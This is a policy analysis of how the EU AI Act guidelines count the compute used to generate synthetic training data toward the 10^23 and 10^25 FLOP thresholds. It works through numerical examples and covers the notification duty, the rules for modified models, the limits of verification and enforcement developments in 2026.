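Before working on the study for the Joint Research Centre, Heim questioned whether cumulative counts had an empirical basis, in a 2024 paper with Leonie Koessler that is also called *Training Compute Thresholds*. The evidence for using compute as a proxy comes mainly from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its pre-training. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs give better predictions of text, but they offer no such chart for generation compute. Adding the two kinds of compute treats a FLOP used to generate data as equal to a FLOP used to train on it, and no one seems to have shown that they are equal.

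In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, using a much larger model to rephrase web text did not produce better training data. This suggests that, at least for this kind of data, compute spent on generation is not equivalent to compute spent on training. That is a better argument against counting generation compute than any of the practical objections, which are mostly about how precise an estimate has to be. But it doesn't show that generation compute should have zero weight, which is what excluding it would mean.

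### Which objections the Commission met

The Commission was aware of some of these problems before it consulted. Its April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope*, already counted synthetic data as "directly feeding into the training of the model". The final text of July 2025 differs in several ways.

| Issue | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
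|---|---|---|
| Data from other companies or their models | Reasonable estimates allowed where precise information is impractical to obtain | No separate rule |
| Discarded samples | Providers may not know the rejection rate and can estimate | All count |
| Publicly accessible synthetic data | No exemption | Generation excluded |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Not addressed | Excluded |
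| Research and experiments | Excluded if they come before the main pre-training run | Excluded if they help only through what people learn |
| Accuracy | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% presumed valid | Total within 30%, in the provider's best judgement |

The Commission most visibly accommodated the objection about auditing, by exempting public data. It did not accommodate the objection about reuse for private data, and it did not grant the industry request to drop the requirement. On discarded data, it chose the stricter of the two possible answers.

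The passage written for providers who buy data was removed, but the 30% margin may help them just as much, because it applies to the whole total. If generation is 10% of the reported figure and the rest is exact, the true generation compute could be four times the estimate and the total would still be within the margin. If generation is half of the reported figure, it could be only 1.6 times the estimate. Developers who depend on synthetic data therefore need a much more accurate estimate of generation compute than those who use a little.

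Erben and colleagues had proposed a different kind of leeway, which the Commission did not adopt. Providers would not have had to track minor operations in detail if these added up to less than 20% of training compute. For a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, even generating two trillion synthetic tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model would have stayed under that limit, as long as the developer discarded few of them.

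### Two lines that are hard to draw

The draft excluded activities that took place before pre-training but included synthetic data generation, even though developers have to generate pre-training data before pre-training starts. The new wording on experiments fixed this oddity. The European Commission now considers how the compute contributed rather than when it was used.

The line between discarded samples and failed experiments is unclear. Suppose a developer writes ten prompts for rephrasing web pages, generates 50 billion tokens with each, trains a small test model on each batch and keeps the best batch. The compute for all 500 billion tokens counts if the other nine batches are discarded samples, but only the compute for 50 billion counts if they are failed experiments. The Commission's reason for counting rejected samples also applies to the nine batches, because the developer needed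 them to find the best one. The exclusion for failed experiments covers those that help only "through lessons learnt by humans", so it would apply if a researcher compared the results and chose a prompt, but not if a program chose it automatically.

Generating the nine batches with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6% of the threshold. The ambiguity therefore matters only to developers who experiment on a much larger scale, and they would be safer counting their batches.

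The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from everything else online, but that reason doesn't quite fit the exemption. It holds for a developer who collects web pages without knowing which ones a model wrote. It doesn't hold for a developer who generated the data and then published it, or for one who downloads FinePhrase, whose makers have disclosed the generator and the number of tokens. It also holds for a private dataset whose seller won't say how it was made, yet that data isn't exempt. Reusability would have been a better reason, since anyone can train on public data, but by giving it the Commission would have conceded much of Erben and colleagues' case.

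### American rules and industry guidance

Two earlier American texts were less explicit than the EU's, and their definitions don't mention synthetic data. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, no longer in force, required reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether even fine-tuning counted toward that figure. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million to train. Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill as counting fine-tuning only if the original model was already over the threshold.

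The main industry guidance is *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of large AI developers. The Forum treats compute as a useful proxy for capability until more direct measures mature, and as one possible trigger for testing a model. Erben and colleagues based their advice on this guidance but found that it needed additions to cover what the Act calls "cumulative" compute.

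## What does counting it change at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP?

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data changes a model's status at 10^25 FLOP only if the model is already fairly close to that threshold. On the natural reading of the guidelines, this compute doesn't affect a model's status at 10^23 FLOP, because the narrower definition of training compute used there excludes it.

### Which models cross 10^25 FLOP

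Let r be the compute used to generate a model's synthetic data divided by the rest of its cumulative training compute. Counting generation multiplies the total by 1 + r, so it moves a model over the 10^25 FLOP threshold only if the rest of its compute is between 10^25 ÷ (1 + r) and 10^25 FLOP.

| Size of generator | Tokens it processes, relative to training tokens | r | Band in which counting matters (FLOP) |
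|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the new model | 30% | 10% | 9.1 × 10^24 to 10^25 |
| Same as the new model | 100% | 33% | 7.5 × 10^24 to 10^25 |
| Three times the new model | 100% | 100% | 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 |
| Nine times the new model | 100% | 300% | 2.5 × 10^24 to 10^25 |

Epoch AI lists the largest known models and estimates their training compute, mostly from a model's size and training data, its hardware or its benchmark scores. The list has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and nearly all of them would be over the threshold whether or not synthetic data generation counted. Another 22 are probably below it, but Epoch AI can't confidently rule them out. The list stops in mid-2025, so today's numbers are higher.

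Epoch AI names a few models in these bands but doesn't count how many are in each. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and would cross 10^25 if generating synthetic data added more than 27%. Meta's video model Movie Gen took slightly under 10^25. Llama 3 70B, at 6.3 × 10^24, is only in the wider band that starts at 5 × 10^24, and would need an extra 59% to cross. Inflection-2.5 is a borderline case. Its developer said it used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which works out at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI lists it at 10^25 because it outperformed an earlier model trained with that much compute.

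For many other models, outsiders can't estimate compute well enough to tell whether it is above the threshold. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly double the true figure. An error of that size changes the total more than counting generation would, unless r is above 1.

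Developers also move through these bands quickly. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer goes from 7.5 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in about ten weeks, and from 5 × 10^24 in five to six months. Counting generation would make its duties start perhaps one model earlier. The rule matters more to a company that keeps building models of about the same size, because counting generation could determine whether the duties ever apply to that company.

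### A model that crosses

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A private generator with 400 billion active parameters produced 4.8 trillion of those tokens, which took another 3.84 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.10 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the Act's 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk.

Any generator with more than about 290 billion active parameters would take the model over the 10^25 threshold, while one with 10 billion would add only about 10^23 FLOP. The example also leaves out the compute the generator used to read its input. If it was rephrasing documents as long as its output, generation would take twice as much compute and the total would be 1.49 × 10^25 FLOP.

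The permitted 30% margin means that the estimate and the true figure can fall on opposite sides of the 10^25 threshold. If the company reports 1.10 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25. If the true figure is 1.10 × 10^25, an honest estimate as low as 8.5 × 10^24 would be within the margin, and the company would not have to notify anyone. When r is below 30%, a provider's estimate would be within the margin even if it left out generation. But the provider could not knowingly leave it out, because the estimate has to reflect its best judgement.

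If the company published the 4.8 trillion tokens early enough to qualify for the exemption, the compute used to generate them would not count, and the total would return to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

### At 10^23 FLOP

Suppose a company trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP. A 30-billion-parameter generator wrote 3 trillion of those tokens, using another 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the narrow definition, which excludes generation, only the 9 × 10^22 FLOP counts, so the model is below the indicative test's 10^23 threshold and outside the general-purpose class. Including generation would raise the total to 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP and bring the model into the class.

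Including generation would affect a proportionally wider band here, because small models often learn from much larger generators. With r at 2, as in this example, the band would start at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Including generation would also fit poorly with how the European Commission chose the threshold. The Commission calculated the compute of its reference models without generation. It also raised the threshold after its consultation, because it had decided that some of its smaller reference models, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

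A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it is broadly competent. Good synthetic data might make it competent. The data would then affect the model's status through what the model can do, regardless of how much compute it took to generate.

### When a provider must notify

A provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends, once it can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to meet the threshold. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, so the company in the first example would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The notification must also describe the estimation method and any approximations.

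A provider will often have generated most of its synthetic pre-training data by the time it estimates its training compute, so it can count that compute from its records. It still has to forecast the compute for rollouts and synthetic data for later fine-tuning.

Erben and colleagues think developers usually know they will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. They proposed that developers send an initial notification when they decide how much compute to allocate, and fuller ones after training and once the model is final. They also warn that a developer can decide on large-scale post-training, including training on vast amounts of synthetic data, at much shorter notice. A company that planned a model of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP and later commits to using another 3.84 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private data for it must notify within two weeks of knowing that the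 total will pass 10^25.

If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. The duties apply from when the model met the threshold, not from the designation date.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

A company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another provider's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

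The European Commission doesn't mention synthetic data in this test, but it uses the term "training compute", so the two definitions should determine whether the compute used to generate it counts. That compute would count for both the original model and the modification if the original poses systemic risk, and for neither if it doesn't.

Suppose a company spends 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP fine-tuning a systemic-risk model whose training compute is secret, and another 10^24 FLOP generating private data for the fine-tuning. The modification totals 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which makes the company the provider of a model with systemic risk. Without the generation compute, it would have stayed below the limit. But counting generation can also help a company that modifies a model, because it can raise the limit. If the original model is known to have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and another 10^25 FLOP to generate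 its training data, the limit is 10^25 FLOP instead of 6.7 × 10^24.

When the original model is just under 10^25 FLOP, the definitions don't clearly settle whether a company that modifies it becomes a provider. Suppose the original used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and no synthetic data, and a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning and 10^24 FLOP of private generation. On the narrow definition, the modification is 25% of the original's compute, which is below the one-third threshold, so the company is not a provider. On the wide definition, it is 37.5%, so the company is a provider, and its model's cumulative total, including the original's compute, is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The wide definition applies "for the purpose of assessing whether" a model poses systemic risk, which favours counting generation here. However, the one-third test determines who the provider is, not whether the model poses systemic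 risk.

Few companies are affected so far. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the test and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

### Ways to lower the count

A company near 10^25 FLOP has an incentive to publish its synthetic data or to use data that is already public, but publishing gives the data to competitors. The 4.8 trillion tokens in the example cost about $2.7 million to generate, at the rough price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP that Erben and colleagues cite. The cost was probably higher, because generation uses chips less efficiently than training.

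Developers can also lower the count by using a smaller generator. For rephrased web text, this saves money and may not reduce quality, as Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from large generators. The incentive is less welcome for hard maths or programming problems, because strong generators and strict filtering add to the counted FLOP.

Developers can also put more compute into training the generator, and the Commission excludes that compute from the new model's total. A developer could use another 10^25 FLOP to train a better generator without raising the new model's total, but sampling ten times as many answers from a weaker generator would raise it.

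A developer may have separate duties for the teacher if it places the teacher on the EU market. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, discusses a possible gap, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. A developer might therefore keep a very large teacher in-house and release only its students. But the European Commission also treats a model as on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Generating the training data for a commercial model is arguably such a process, though the Commission's examples don't cover it.

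### What the AI Office can check

The AI Office has to rely largely on what providers tell it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical means of verifying reported training compute. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chip-hours a customer used. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power consumption and network traffic, and did so with 95% accuracy in one set of tests. However, researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

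Generation is harder to identify than training, because a model writing training data does much the same computation as one answering customers. Chips that count their own operations wouldn't solve this, since the count wouldn't show what the output was for. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use.

Comparing a provider's chip-based estimate with one based on parameters and tokens would catch only large omissions. Erben and colleagues note that the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and their example of an implausible mismatch is a gap of more than tenfold. In the first example, a company that left out synthetic data generation would understate its total by only 35%. It is also harder for the EU to compel cloud companies to hand over their records because about three-quarters of data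 centres are outside Europe.

The AI Office can demand documents from a provider, and Stan reported that refusing an information request can lead to a fine. The Office could answer most questions about synthetic data from complete logs of which generator ran and how many tokens it processed. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has also launched a whistleblower tool. Employees are probably the most likely source of evidence about omitted data, because they know what the company generated.

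Staffing is another constraint. The evaluation unit had 36 people in late July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter to EU leaders in November, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

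### Contesting the presumption, and designation

When notifying the European Commission, a provider can contest the presumption by using actual or forecast benchmark scores to argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

The standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so the provider of a model at 1.10 × 10^25 FLOP should have a reasonable case. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in early 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 40 times as much. But the provider must prove its case, and must comply with the duties while the Commission decides. It also can't argue that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of managing the risk.

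The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. A company that published its dataset to stay at 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP could still end up with the same duties as one above the threshold. In a borderline case, counting generation mainly decides whether the provider must first notify the Commission and make its case, or the Commission must first justify a designation.

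### Proposals to raise the threshold

Raising the threshold would affect many more models than changing what counts toward it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP because they think the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to review the threshold twice a year.

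Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude is speculative. If the threshold were 10^26, counting the compute used to generate synthetic data would matter in bands ten times higher than at 10^25. None of the listed figures falls between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26. The wider band, from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26, includes GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth, and two more models are at its lower edge.

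The Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its 2026 priorities, according to an internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but that by April it had not committed to doing so. It does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold since then, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* does not mention the threshold among the main amendments.

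### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. 虎嗅网 reported that more than 30 providers received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes that the AI Office now expects them to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. A provider whose model is near 10^25 FLOP can hardly do that without estimating the compute it used to generate synthetic data.

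Public attention has since been on safety incidents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about their incidents, including how each had changed its safety practices. These inquiries are unlikely to test the rule on synthetic data, because both companies' leading models are almost certainly well above 10^25 FLOP even without counting the compute used to generate it.
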